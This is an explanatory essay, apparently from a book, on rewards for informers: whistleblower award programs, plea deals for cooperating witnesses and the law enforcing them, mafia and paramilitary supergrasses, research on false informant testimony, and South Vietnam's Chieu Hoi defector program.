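Critics say that rewards encourage disgruntled employees to make baseless accusations. Dey and colleagues tested this with more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits from 1994 to 2012. During that period, three federal appeals courts issued rulings that raised the likely rewards in their regions. One ruling allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint. After these rulings, whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more suits in the affected courts than otherwise expected.

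The additional suits do not appear to have been mostly baseless. If they had been, the Department of Justice would have dismissed more of them quickly and fewer would have ended in settlements. Its investigations became 36.5 percent longer, and the share of suits it joined and the share that defendants settled each rose by about 3 percent. Overwork at the Department might explain the longer investigations, but not the increase in settlements. Dyck and colleagues likewise found that frivolous shareholder suits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere.

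Many claims are still weak. Fewer than 30 percent of the suits that Dey and colleagues examined in detail ended in a settlement. Two people submitted about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025. A false tip earns nothing under either program, but someone still has to read it. The SEC can permanently exclude a person who makes three frivolous claims for awards, and it excluded five people that year.

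Protection may attract more false reports than money does. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work can make a false report to keep the job, and can benefit even if the accusation fails. In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) gave some subjects protection from dismissal on easy terms. Those subjects made more truthful reports but also more false ones, and the false reports gave the subjects playing prosecutors less reason to investigate. Stricter conditions for protection reduced the problem.

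The other common objection is that rewards tempt employees to go straight to the government when their company could have fixed the problem. Dey and colleagues found that the share of whistleblowers who had complained internally before suing did not fall. The SEC may increase an award for someone who used the company's reporting system first. But a 2018 Supreme Court ruling limits Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation to people who have reported to the SEC, which gives a cautious employee a reason to go to the SEC early.

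According to the whistleblowers' lawsuits, most companies ignored internal complaints, and only 6 percent opened an investigation. This sample probably understates how often internal reporting works, because a company that investigates and fixes a problem is less likely to end up in it.

### What whistleblowers lose

Of the 17 employees whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 14 said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Dey and colleagues found much the same in their larger sample, where companies fired more than a third of the employees who sued and only 21 percent reported no retaliation.

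The two studies differ more on what happened to whistleblowers afterward. Dyck and colleagues concluded that whistleblowers without a claim to a reward mostly lose by coming forward, and noted that many said they would not do it again. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex, similar age and similar position. One, five and ten years after the suit, the whistleblowers' incomes were about 7 to 9 percent lower, a difference of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. Dey and colleagues estimated each person's income from the median for their neighborhood, so a large pay cut would not show up unless the person moved. They also found little sign of lasting harm outside work, such as more divorces.

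Dey and colleagues estimate the expected reward at about $140,000, which would cover more than 21 years of lost income at $6,500 a year. But most suits fail, so the average combines a few large payments with many cases in which the whistleblower gets nothing. Someone with no savings might reasonably turn down that gamble even if it pays well on average.

### Birkenfeld and rewards for participants

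The people who know most about a fraud have often helped commit it. Paying them creates moral hazard, and because the reward grows with the fraud, even an innocent witness has a reason to delay reporting it. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Under the False Claims Act, a judge may reduce the share of a whistleblower who planned the fraud, and a whistleblower convicted for a role in it receives nothing.

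Under a law passed in 2006, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays whistleblowers 15 to 30 percent of what it collects in large tax cases. The best-known recipient is Bradley Birkenfeld, an American who had helped rich clients hide money from the IRS while working for the Swiss bank UBS in Geneva. In 2007 he offered the Department of Justice information about the scheme and asked for immunity. Prosecutors refused, but he talked to them anyway, and to the IRS, the Securities and Exchange Commission and a Senate committee. In February 2009 UBS agreed to pay $780 million and to identify some of its American clients.

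By then Birkenfeld had pleaded guilty to conspiracy. At his sentencing, the prosecutor told the judge that the government would probably not have discovered the scheme without him, but also that he had concealed his work for his biggest client, a California property developer, and could have avoided prosecution by being candid. The judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, ten more than the prosecution had requested, and he served about two and a half years. In September 2012, weeks after his release, the IRS awarded him $104 million. He was eligible despite his conviction because the law withholds rewards only from people convicted of planning and initiating the scheme, and he had joined one that already existed.

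Birkenfeld's case showed other bankers thinking of coming forward that the IRS paid even a convicted felon, but also that its reward gave no protection from prosecutors. The bigger deterrent may have been that he went to prison in January 2010, before he had any assurance of being paid.

### The fall in SEC awards

SEC awards have fallen sharply since 2023, although the statutory percentages have not changed.

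| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (October to December 2025), according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Awards then resumed, and by August the SEC had awarded about $88 million, nearly 90 percent of it to three people, by Whistleblower Network News' calculation. Based on the full-year figure in WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), the agency awarded roughly $70 million more in the last weeks of the fiscal year.

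Annual totals are a poor measure of whether the SEC is keeping its word. A single award of $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 total, and awards come long after the tips that earned them. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reports that the SEC had to process claims in 2025 with 17 percent fewer staff, and that it paid out about $171 million that year, mostly for awards from earlier years. The slump also didn't affect every agency. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives and has its own program, granted 15 awards totaling more than $158 million, according to Fuson (2026).

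The SEC's denials are more worrying. Law360's *Evaluating the SEC's Rising Whistleblower Denial Rate* (2025) counted 84 denials and 17 awards in 2025 up to early September, a denial rate of 83 percent, compared with 67 percent in 2024 and 75 percent in 2023. Many denied claimants had sent information that the SEC never used, so a high rate doesn't by itself mean that the SEC cheated anyone. But in May 2025 the agency denied an award to people who had taken their information to the press before sending it to the SEC. It had waived such requirements in some earlier cases, but said it would now read the rules more strictly. The SEC also refused to reward a tipster who had revealed where a defendant was hiding assets, a decision that the National Law Review criticized.

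Congress set the award range at 10 to 30 percent, but the SEC decides who is eligible. A tipster can therefore know the range and still be unable to predict whether the agency will accept the claim.

The SEC received about 11,000 tips in both fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024 and about 15,000 in fiscal 2025, excluding those from two people who submit thousands each year. The increase suggests that potential tipsters had not lost faith, but many of the 2025 tips must have arrived before the stricter policy was widely known, and a count of tips reveals little about their quality. Apart from the policy, future awards may shrink because they are capped at 30 percent of the penalty, and WilmerHale's figures show that the sanctions the SEC obtained fell from $8.2 billion in fiscal 2024 to $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026.

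### The Zafirov ruling

In 2024, a federal judge ruled that the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions, which let whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf, are unconstitutional. The case was *Zafirov*, a suit against Florida Medical Associates. The judge reasoned that these whistleblowers exercise the powers of a federal officer. The Constitution requires the president, a department head or a court to appoint such officers, so the judge dismissed the suit. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, no federal court had struck down the provisions before.

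An appeals court reversed the decision in September 2026. It held that an office must continue when one person replaces another, whereas a whistleblower's role belongs to one person and ends with the case. Whistleblowers also receive no government salary. The court did not decide whether private citizens may enforce federal law with so little supervision by the president, which the trial judge must now consider. Other courts are hearing similar challenges, and several Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the question.

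A whistleblower who files today may therefore wait years for a reward that the courts could abolish in the meantime. Even so, whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal 2025, the year after the judge's original decision.

### The first antitrust reward

In January 2026 the Department of Justice announced its first reward for reporting an antitrust crime. A whistleblower received $1 million, about 30 percent of the $3.28 million fine that the car-auction company EBLOCK paid over bid rigging. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) reports that the program, which began in May 2025, pays 15 to 30 percent of criminal fines above $1 million. The program relies on the Postal Service's legal power to pay rewards, so the crime must have harmed the Postal Service in some way. In the EBLOCK case it was enough that the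 conspirators had sent documents by mail.

The reward also puts pressure on companies that might apply for leniency, because a company can lose automatic leniency if an employee reports the cartel first. Omeed Assefi, a senior Antitrust Division official, said the "race is faster now" because employees have a reason to report before their employers do.

In the earlier cartel example, a company with a 0.1 chance of being caught did better by staying silent, as long as it trusted its partner. Suppose ten employees know about the cartel, and the reward gives each of them an independent 0.02 chance of reporting it. The chance of being caught rises to about 0.26, and the value of silence falls from 0.8 to about −1.2. The company now does better by accepting a promise of full forgiveness that it would previously have turned down, even though no single employee is likely to talk.

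## Plea deals and the testimony they buy

Prosecutors trying to break up a drug ring or a Mafia family need witnesses from inside it, and those witnesses usually face prison themselves. In the United States, the usual reward for their help is a shorter sentence, and about one federal defendant in ten receives one for helping to prosecute somebody else. Unlike companies applying for leniency, these defendants generally can't read in advance what they will get, because a prosecutor decides after they have helped whether the help was good enough.

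### From the first interview to the sentence

A defendant who wants to cooperate usually starts with a proffer, an interview in which prosecutors find out what the defendant knows. Beforehand, prosecutors sign a letter promising not to use the defendant's statements as direct evidence at trial. Lawyers call this arrangement "queen for a day," and its protection is narrow. Most such letters let investigators follow up any lead and let prosecutors quote the interview if the defendant later tells a different story in court. If a dealer reveals where drugs are hidden, investigators can seize them even if no deal follows. Federal law also offers a stronger protection, in which a court orders a witness to testify and prosecutors can't use the testimony, or anything they learn from it, against the witness.

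If the interview goes well, the two sides sign a written agreement. The defendant typically pleads guilty, promises to testify truthfully, and agrees to postpone sentencing until the other trials are over. *United States v. Singleton* (1999), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, describes one such deal. Napoleon Douglas, a member of a cocaine conspiracy, agreed to testify. In return, the government promised not to prosecute him for related offenses and to tell his sentencing judge and a state parole board how much he had cooperated, but it did not promise a sentence of any particular length.

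The most valuable thing a federal prosecutor can offer is a "substantial assistance" motion, which asks the judge for a lower sentence because the defendant helped investigate or prosecute someone else. Many drug crimes carry a mandatory minimum sentence, and a judge cannot go below it to reward cooperation unless the prosecutor files this motion.

### Payment after testimony

A witness who received a shorter sentence before testifying might claim at trial to remember very little. Prosecutors can avoid this by waiting until after the testimony to file the motion for a reduced sentence. But by the time the witness learns whether the prosecutor will file it, they have pleaded guilty, described their own crimes and made enemies of their former partners.

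Prosecutors can delay the reward even further, because a procedural rule, Rule 35(b), lets them ask for a sentence to be reduced after the defendant has started serving it. In *U.S. v. White*, a defendant who had helped before his sentencing complained that the government was holding back its motion because it could still reward him later, after he had helped more. He argued that prosecutors had to decide in good faith, at the time of sentencing, whether he had already earned a reduction. That would have made the deal more like a staged exchange, with a reward due for the first stage of help.

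Rewarding testimony afterward also gives the witness a reason to say what the prosecutor wants to hear. Suppose a witness faces 10 years in prison, or 4 if the prosecutor files the motion. The witness's truthful testimony is useful but vague, and gives a 60 percent chance of the motion. Falsely claiming that the defendant confessed would raise that to 90 percent, but a witness caught lying gets 15 years. If the chance of being caught is 5 percent, the expected sentence is about 5.1 years for lying and 6.4 for telling the truth. Telling the truth gives the shorter expected sentence only when the chance of being caught exceeds about 17 percent.

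Prosecutors could remove the temptation to slant testimony by promising to file the motion for a lower sentence in return for any truthful account, however little it helped their case. Cooperation agreements do require the truth, but the prosecutor judges whether the witness has told it, often after forming a firm view of what happened. The prosecutor also needs the witness because other evidence is thin.

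### How far courts enforce the promise

The basic rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Santobello v. New York* (1971). New York had charged Santobello with two gambling felonies. He pleaded guilty to a lesser offense with a maximum sentence of one year, after a prosecutor promised not to recommend a sentence. Months later a different prosecutor, apparently unaware of the promise, asked for the maximum. The judge said the request made no difference to him and imposed the full year.

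The justices set the judgment aside. They wrote that when a guilty plea depends to a significant degree on a prosecutor's promise, "such promise must be fulfilled," and that it did not matter that the breach was accidental. They left the state court to choose between having another judge sentence Santobello and letting him withdraw his plea. Three justices would have let him withdraw it, as he had asked. Withdrawal works well for a defendant who has only pleaded guilty, but it helps much less if he has already testified against dangerous people.

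Two months later, in *Giglio v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial because prosecutors had not told the jury about a promise to a witness. Robert Taliento, a bank teller, had helped pass $2,300 in forged money orders, and he was the only witness who linked John Giglio to the scheme. One federal prosecutor promised Taliento that he would not be prosecuted if he testified. A second prosecutor, who handled the trial and said he did not know about the promise, told the jury that there had been none. The Court held that a promise by one government attorney counts as the government's, at least for deciding what a jury must hear, and that large offices must keep their lawyers informed of such promises.

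A third official in that case, the head of the office, said he had told Taliento to rely on the "good judgment and conscience of the Government." Vague assurances like this are convenient for prosecutors because they are hard to enforce and let a witness tell the jury, as Taliento did, that he might still face charges.

Harold Wade, the defendant in *Wade v. United States* (1992), helped the government without a promise of anything in return. After police found 978 grams of cocaine, two handguns and more than $22,000 in his house, he gave them information that led to another dealer's arrest, then pleaded guilty to every charge. The government did not file a motion for a lower sentence, so he received the 10-year minimum for the drugs and another five years for the guns. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that judges can review a refusal to file the motion, but that helping the government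 does not by itself entitle a defendant even to a hearing about why it refused.

The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, later summarized the test, under which a judge can intervene if prosecutors refused to file the motion because of something like the defendant's race or religion, or for a reason unrelated to any legitimate government purpose. It rejected the trial judge's view that bad faith was enough. A defendant whose agreement promises a motion has a stronger claim, because *Santobello* applies. Prosecutors therefore often reserve "sole discretion" in the agreement to decide whether the defendant has earned the motion, and some appeals courts then give the defendant little more protection than Wade had.

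Courts have occasionally enforced a promise that nobody wrote down as a bargain. In 2005 Bruce Castor, a Pennsylvania district attorney, announced that he would not charge the comedian Bill Cosby with sexual assault because the evidence was too weak. Castor later said he had meant the decision to be permanent, so that Cosby would lose his right to remain silent in his accuser's civil suit. Cosby answered questions in four depositions and made damaging admissions. A later district attorney in the same office charged Cosby in 2015. Prosecutors used the admissions at trial, and a jury convicted him in 2018.

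Pennsylvania's highest court threw out the conviction in 2021 and barred another trial. It held that Cosby had reasonably relied on Castor's announcement when he gave up his right to silence, and that letting him withdraw his answers would not put him back where he had been. The trial judge had found that Castor never made a binding promise of immunity. The ruling protects people who have already kept their side of an informal arrangement. But like Stolt-Nielsen, Cosby got the benefit of the promise only after prosecutors had broken it, and by then he had spent nearly three years in prison.

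### Whether leniency is a bribe

For nine days in 1998, prosecutors in six western and central states faced the possibility that cooperation deals were crimes. Sonya Singleton, whom Douglas had testified against, cited a federal law under which "whoever" gives a witness "anything of value" for testimony commits a crime. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Singleton* (1998), three judges agreed and held that the trial court should have excluded Douglas's testimony. *Leniency in Exchange for Testimony* (2000) quotes their view that buying testimony perverts justice just as much when the government does it. Taylor points out in *Prosecutors Take Note* that the ruling would still have allowed deals for other kinds of help. Prosecutors could also have called accomplices as witnesses if they promised them nothing for testifying.

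The full court withdrew the decision almost at once and reversed it in January 1999. The majority reasoned that "whoever" does not cover the government acting as prosecutor, and that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to abolish a practice rooted in the common law. A prosecutor who offered a witness something other than a traditional concession would lose this protection.

Judge Carlos Lucero reached the same result but thought the majority's reading of "whoever" would let a prosecutor buy false testimony without violating the bribery law. He relied instead on the laws in which Congress had specifically authorized sentence reductions, immunity and witness protection. His reasoning is more convincing, because it explains why a prosecutor may give a witness a lower sentence but not a cash bribe. Neither approach removes the imbalance Singleton complained of, which is that the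 government can reward witnesses with leniency while a defendant has nothing lawful to offer them.

### Whether one office's promise binds another

Federal prosecutors work in 94 districts, most of which have their own US attorney. In 2007 the US attorney's office in southern Florida drafted a 60-count indictment against the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who had sexually abused many underage girls. It then agreed not to prosecute him if he pleaded guilty to two state crimes and accepted 18 months in jail. The agreement also said that "the United States" would not charge any of his potential co-conspirators. Epstein served about a year. Federal prosecutors in New York indicted him in 2019, and in 2020 they charged his associate Ghislaine Maxwell, who is now serving a 20-year sentence.

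In *United States v. Maxwell* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected Maxwell's argument that "the United States" meant the whole federal government. In that court, a deal binds only the office that made it unless there is evidence that the parties intended it to bind others. The judges found no such evidence. The agreement protected Epstein himself only "in this District," and Justice Department policy barred one office from binding other districts without written approval from them or from the head of the Criminal Division.

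Maxwell then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, citing *Santobello* and *Giglio* and the rule that courts read unclear agreements against the government. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025) replied that these principles require prosecutors to keep their promises but do not settle what they promised. It argued that "the United States" is common shorthand for a prosecutor's office, and that it would be strange for Epstein's accomplices to have wider protection than he did. The prosecutor who handled Epstein's case had also told investigators that she never considered that he might be trying to protect anyone beyond the four assistants named in the agreement.

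That is a good answer to Maxwell, who had given the government nothing in return for the promise. It offers less reassurance to a cooperating witness who takes the words "the United States" in an agreement literally. *SCOTUS Denies Ghislaine Maxwell's Cert Petition* (2025) reports that her petition cited four appeals courts that read such words as binding the whole government unless the agreement says otherwise, and one that sided with the federal appeals court in New York. Her lawyers warned in the *Reply in Support of Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that trust would collapse if the same promise meant different things in different parts of the country.

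The Supreme Court declined to hear Maxwell's case on October 6, 2025. Her later attempt to overturn her conviction, based on what she called new evidence, also failed, according to PBS's *Federal judge rejects Ghislaine Maxwell's 'miscarriage of justice' claim* (2026). The Court's refusal leaves the disagreement in place, so under *Giglio* a jury may have to hear about a promise from one federal office that another office is free to ignore. A defense lawyer can reduce this risk by having the agreement name every office it binds and getting each office to approve it.

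### Informers in Palermo and Belfast

Italy and Northern Ireland both relied heavily on informers in the 1980s, with very different results. Tommaso Buscetta, a senior Sicilian mafioso, began talking to the magistrate Giovanni Falcone in 1984. Italy offered reduced sentences to terrorists who turned state's evidence, but had no comparable law for Mafia members yet. Buscetta had other reasons to talk, since a rival faction had murdered several of his relatives, two of his sons had disappeared, and he could expect to be killed too if he went home.

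Buscetta described the Sicilian Mafia as a single organization run by a commission, which helped prosecutors charge its leaders with murders that others had carried out. The trial opened in Palermo in 1986 with more than 450 defendants. In December 1987 the court convicted about 340 and acquitted more than 100, so the judges evidently did not accept everything the informers told them. Italy's highest criminal court upheld the central findings in January 1992, and the Mafia killed Falcone that May.

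Leonardo Vitale, an earlier informer, fared much worse after he confessed to the Palermo police in 1973 and named many of his associates. The courts acquitted most of them and sent Vitale to a psychiatric institution, and a gunman killed him in 1984, soon after his release. In 1989 the Mafia murdered the mother, sister and aunt of another informer, Francesco Marino Mannoia. A 1991 law offered cooperating mafiosi shorter sentences and set up protection for them and their families. By the mid-1990s Italy had more than a thousand such informers.

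In Northern Ireland, the police recruited about two dozen informers from republican and loyalist armed groups in the early 1980s. Newspapers called them supergrasses, and their accusations led to roughly 600 arrests. The authorities gave some of them immunity and promised new lives elsewhere. But most of the major convictions did not survive:

| Informer | Group | People jailed | Convictions overturned |
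|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bennett | Ulster Volunteer Force (loyalist) | 14 | 14 |
| Christopher Black | Provisional IRA (republican) | 22 | 18 |
| Harry Kirkpatrick | Irish National Liberation Army (republican) | 25 | 24 |

Single judges heard these cases without a jury, to prevent jurors from being intimidated. They were legally required to bear in mind the danger of convicting someone on an accomplice's word alone, but they were allowed to do so and often did. The appeal judges were more skeptical of witnesses who had committed serious crimes themselves and had strong reasons to please the police.

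The armed groups also put pressure on the informers by kidnapping Kirkpatrick's wife and the father of another supergrass, Raymond Gilmour. The IRA made a competing offer, promising not to harm informers who retracted their evidence. Many supergrasses did so before trial, which suggests the state's promise of protection was not always enough, especially for relatives who stayed behind.

Corroboration probably explains much of the difference between the two countries. Falcone's team checked what informers told them against bank records, wiretaps and one another's accounts. Italy's 1988 code of criminal procedure then required judges to weigh an accomplice's accusation together with other evidence that confirms it. But Italian courts can count a second informer as confirmation, and informers can coordinate their stories or learn them from the same investigators. In 1985 a court sentenced the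 television presenter Enzo Tortora to 10 years on the word of members of the Camorra, the Neapolitan mafia, and an appeals court cleared him the next year. Vincenzo Scarantino's false account of the 1992 bombing that killed the magistrate Paolo Borsellino sent several innocent men to prison for life, and courts did not clear them until 2017.

Protection made cooperation possible in both countries, but it did not make the testimony true. The United States has run the best-known program since the early 1970s and took in Buscetta. The US Marshals Service says it has protected more than 19,000 witnesses and relatives, and that nobody who followed its rules has been killed. A record like this makes cooperating seem less dangerous to a witness. But relocation, housing and a living allowance are also benefits, so they give a witness another reason to seem useful.

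Italy tightened its terms for informers in 2001. An informer must now disclose everything important within six months of agreeing to cooperate, and must normally serve at least a quarter of the sentence before release. The deadline makes it harder for informers to save up accusations and trade them one by one for further favors.

### How often purchased testimony is false

Nobody knows what share of paid witnesses lie, but researchers can count how many wrongful convictions involved informants. In *Convicting the Innocent* (2011), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined the first 250 people exonerated by DNA tests in the United States and found that informants had testified against 52 of them (21 percent). *The Snitch System*, from Northwestern University's law school, counted 111 people released from death row since the 1970s and found that informants had played a part in 51 of the cases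 (46 percent).

These figures show that false informant testimony is a recurring cause of wrongful convictions, but they don't measure how often informants lie. Many of the informants were prisoners who claimed that a cellmate had confessed to them. Such a witness can invent a whole conversation, whereas an accomplice like Douglas at least took part in the crime. The higher death-row figure may partly reflect the pressure to solve murders with little physical evidence.

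Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of an incentive, because the experimenters know what happened. *Snitching, Lies and Computer Crashes* (Swanner, Beike and Cole, 2010) reports two studies with 332 students. In the second, a student worked beside a confederate of the experimenters when a computer crashed. The confederate either admitted or denied causing the crash, and the experimenters then asked the student to sign a statement that the confederate had confessed. Offering an incentive produced more signatures when the confederate had denied it, making the statement false, but not when the confederate had admitted it.

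The students had no prison sentence to avoid, and nobody punished them for lying, so the experiment does not show how often witnesses lie in real trials. Its result also differs from the evidence on fraud whistleblowers, where higher rewards did not seem to bring in mostly baseless suits. A whistleblower generally gets nothing unless the government recovers money, often after a long investigation of documents, but a cooperating witness can be rewarded for a story that nobody can check.

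Jurors seem to be poor at allowing for a witness's incentive to testify. Neuschatz and colleagues (2008), in *The Effects of Accomplice Witnesses and Jailhouse Informants on Jury Decision Making*, gave mock jurors a trial summary in which a witness reported that the defendant had confessed. Hearing about a confession made jurors more likely to convict, and telling them that the witness had received an incentive made no significant difference. In a later study by Neuschatz and colleagues, an expert's warning about such witnesses did not help either. Real jurors have more to go on than a summary, because they can watch a defense lawyer cross-examine the witness.

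### Corroboration and disclosure as safeguards

A corroboration rule weakens the incentive to lie by making a false story less likely to succeed. For the witness facing 10 years, honesty would be the better choice if investigators could expose more than about one lie in six. Federal courts allow a conviction on an accomplice's word alone, but several American states, including New York and California, do not.

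The quality of the supporting evidence matters more than its amount. An accomplice can describe a robbery perfectly but name an enemy in place of a friend. Useful corroboration therefore has to connect the accused to the crime, as a phone record or fingerprint might. Even details that only the culprit should know can mislead. Garrett found that informants in the exoneration cases had often supplied such details, although the defendants were innocent and could not have told them. The informants may have learned the details from the police, the press or other prisoners.

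The value of disclosure under *Giglio* depends on how the defense uses the information. If the mock-jury studies are right, just telling jurors about a deal has little effect. A defense lawyer who knows about the deal can do more, for instance by looking for earlier cases in which the same witness made a similar claim. But more than nine in ten federal convictions now come from guilty pleas, and in 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors do not have to reveal evidence undermining their witnesses before a defendant pleads guilty. A defendant may therefore plead guilty because of a cooperating witness without ever learning what the government promised that witness.

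## The Chieu Hoi program for Viet Cong defectors

South Vietnam used the Chieu Hoi program, usually translated as "Open Arms," to encourage defections from the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas fighting its government. To defect, a guerrilla had to slip away from armed comrades and walk toward armed enemies, trusting a leaflet's promise that they wouldn't shoot. A cooperating witness, by contrast, can have a lawyer read the agreement and may get a judge to enforce it. Koch (1973), in *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971*, counted more than 194,000 defectors. She had worked on the program and wrote its history for the RAND Corporation, a research organization that did much of its work for the US military.

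### From Malaya and the Philippines to Vietnam

One of Chieu Hoi's two models was a program in the Philippines in the early 1950s. Ramon Magsaysay, first as defense secretary and then as president, offered amnesty and farmland to the communist-led Huk rebels. The army resettled only a few hundred of them, but the offer countered the Huks' own promise of land for the landless.

In Malaya, where the British fought communist guerrillas from 1948 to 1960, the authorities put people they captured on trial but helped those who surrendered return to civilian life. Before helping them, the authorities made them carry out tasks so damaging to the guerrillas that rejoining them would be dangerous. The tasks served the same purpose as the blackmail material in Schelling's kidnapping story.

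RAND's 2006 review of its counterinsurgency research judged the Malayan combination of rewards and informal amnesty more successful than Chieu Hoi. The Malayan effort was also much smaller. By the official count, about 2,700 guerrillas surrendered in Malaya during the whole conflict, fewer than South Vietnam took in during many months of 1969. Millen (2020), in *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, writes that the authorities in Malaya studied why guerrillas surrendered and adjusted the offer accordingly.

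Robert Thompson, a British adviser who had served in Malaya, persuaded South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, to accept the idea, while American advisers who knew the Philippine program persuaded Diem's brother. Neither brother wanted an amnesty. In a proclamation in April 1963, Diem invited guerrillas to return, but offered those who had broken the law only a chance to earn clemency through "meritorious patriotic acts." Even so, almost 5,000 people came in during the first three months.

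| Year | Defectors | Classed as fighters |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 11,248 | not available |
| 1964 | 5,417 | not available |
| 1965 | 11,123 | 71% |
| 1966 | 20,242 | 64% |
| 1967 | 27,178 | 65% |
| 1968 | 18,171 | 69% |
| 1969 | 47,023 | 60% |
| 1970 | 32,565 | 52% |
| 1971 | 20,357 | 54% |

(These figures add up to slightly less than 194,000 because Koch's total runs to the end of the Vietnamese lunar year.)

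The number of defectors rose and fell with the government's prospects. It dropped from 1,700 in May 1963 to fewer than 100 that November, when Diem's generals overthrew him. In the first quarter of 1968, when the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese attacked cities across the country in the Tet Offensive, 2,541 people defected, compared with 10,603 a year earlier. The record year for defections came after the offensive had failed and the government was taking over large parts of the countryside. A guerrilla considering defection had to judge both whether the government would keep its promise and whether it would survive long enough to do so.

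Expansion also made it physically easier to defect, so we can't attribute the whole increase to confidence. Once the government had held an area for a while, the people most willing to leave the Viet Cong had already done so, and defections fell. By the end of 1971 the United States was withdrawing its advisers from the program and planned to stop funding it in mid-1973.

### One defector's route

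In 1966 the typical defector was between 15 and 25, had at most two years of schooling, and had spent less than a year in the Viet Cong. He had probably seen a safe-conduct pass, a leaflet in several languages that asked soldiers to receive the bearer. In March 1969 alone, planes dropped 713 million leaflets of all kinds. He may also have heard from his family. Each year the government ran a campaign around Tet, the lunar new year, when relatives gather, and defections rose to two or three times the normal rate. Douglas Pike, an American authority on the Viet Cong, believed that about half of all defectors negotiated their return beforehand instead of simply turning up with a pass.

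Suppose our defector gives himself up to the council of a village under government control. He doesn't need a pass, since the rules cover anyone who comes in voluntarily. Officials send him to a district post and then to a center in the provincial capital, where interrogators first ask for information that will soon be out of date, such as where his unit is camped. They also try to find out whether the Viet Cong sent him. He gets a reward if he brings in a weapon or leads troops to a cache. By 1970 these rewards ranged from about $10 for a handgun to several thousand dollars for a large cache.

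Defectors stayed at a Chieu Hoi center for 45 to 60 days, often with their families, and received food, clothes and a little spending money. They had to attend lectures on the government's aims, which instructors often read aloud from a script. The lectures did not impress defectors who had been through the Viet Cong's much livelier indoctrination. Defectors could also learn a trade such as barbering or carpentry, but only about 12,000 people completed any training from 1964 to 1969, less than a tenth of those who defected in that period.

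The defector then left with about $10 and a six-month exemption from the draft. He needed an identity card to find work or travel safely, and in 1966 the police could take six to eight months to issue one. By 1969 they had cut this to about two months. If the Viet Cong controlled his home village, he could move to one of 38 hamlets built for defectors. The quality of the houses there annoyed the families of government soldiers. A 1966 survey found that 63 percent of defectors had farmed before joining the Viet Cong, but only 11 percent farmed after leaving. Unemployment among them had risen from 2 to 14 percent.

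About a fifth of defectors volunteered for military service. Some joined armed propaganda teams, whose members went into contested villages to show that the government had not killed them. Others became Kit Carson Scouts, guiding American units through areas where they had recently fought for the Viet Cong. Only one of the first six scouts survived the war's early years. Scouting also left them little chance of returning to the Viet Cong, much as the required tasks had for defectors in Malaya.

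The centers mattered because the government could lose defectors by failing to look after them. In the last week of November 1964, according to Koch, about 4,000 people surrendered in one southern province after a leaflet campaign that nobody had mentioned to the provincial authorities. There was no food, housing or medical care for them, and most left within a week. (The figure is hard to reconcile with the official total of 5,417 for the entire year, unless most of them left before anyone registered them.)

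Better treatment raised the official cost per defector from $14 in the early years to $350 by 1969. The $350 must leave out some overheads, because the 1969 budget of $28.5 million works out to about $600 per defector. Even $600 was tiny by the standards of the war. Koch repeats an estimate that the allies would have lost more than 3,000 lives eliminating the 17,671 fighters who defected in 1967. But this assumes that the defectors, many of whom were already looking for a way out, would have fought as hard as the men who stayed.

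### Hardship, fear and family

*Inducements and Deterrents to Defection* (Goure, 1968) analyzed interviews with 125 defectors and ranked their motives by how often the defectors mentioned them. Personal hardship came first, followed by fear of being killed, the poverty of their families, criticism and punishment by superiors, homesickness, and anger at being refused leave. Disagreement with Viet Cong policies and aims came seventh, just ahead of losing faith in a Viet Cong victory. None of the twelve motives listed was a reward from the government.

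Carrier and Thomson (1966), in *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale*, used interviews and the personnel cards of more than a thousand defectors and reached similar conclusions. The finding is more believable because the defectors had good reason to tell their hosts that they had become disillusioned with communism, yet most talked about hunger, illness and their families. Many still approved of some of the Viet Cong's aims and even expected it to win.

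In another set of interviews, defectors whom the Viet Cong had forced to join had served a median of 7.5 months before leaving, compared with 36 months for volunteers. The researchers interviewed only defectors, so these figures don't show how many forced recruits stayed.

In terms of the inequality from the first section, these defectors expected little from holding out. Life in the jungle was miserable and they could die at any moment, so they could prefer the government's offer without a large reward or much love for the government. They mostly needed to believe that they would survive defecting and could support their families afterward.

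Most of the interviews took place before the government greatly increased its rewards, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of money than they might seem. In *The Chieu Hoi Program and Perceptions of Reality*, Chaput (2000) recounts that the early leaflets copied Korean War themes such as family and ancestor worship, and that around 1967 the planners switched to money and other tangible benefits because they thought the old messages were failing. He thinks the propaganda's actual effect is almost impossible to measure.

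### What kept people from defecting

The Viet Cong made defection punishable by death. It organized soldiers in cells of three who lived and fought together and rarely let one another out of sight, so a man planning to defect had to hide it from the other two. Political officers collected and burned leaflets and tried to drown out loudspeaker broadcasts. According to a 1970 report, anyone who killed a defector would receive an honor previously reserved for killing at least ten enemy soldiers.

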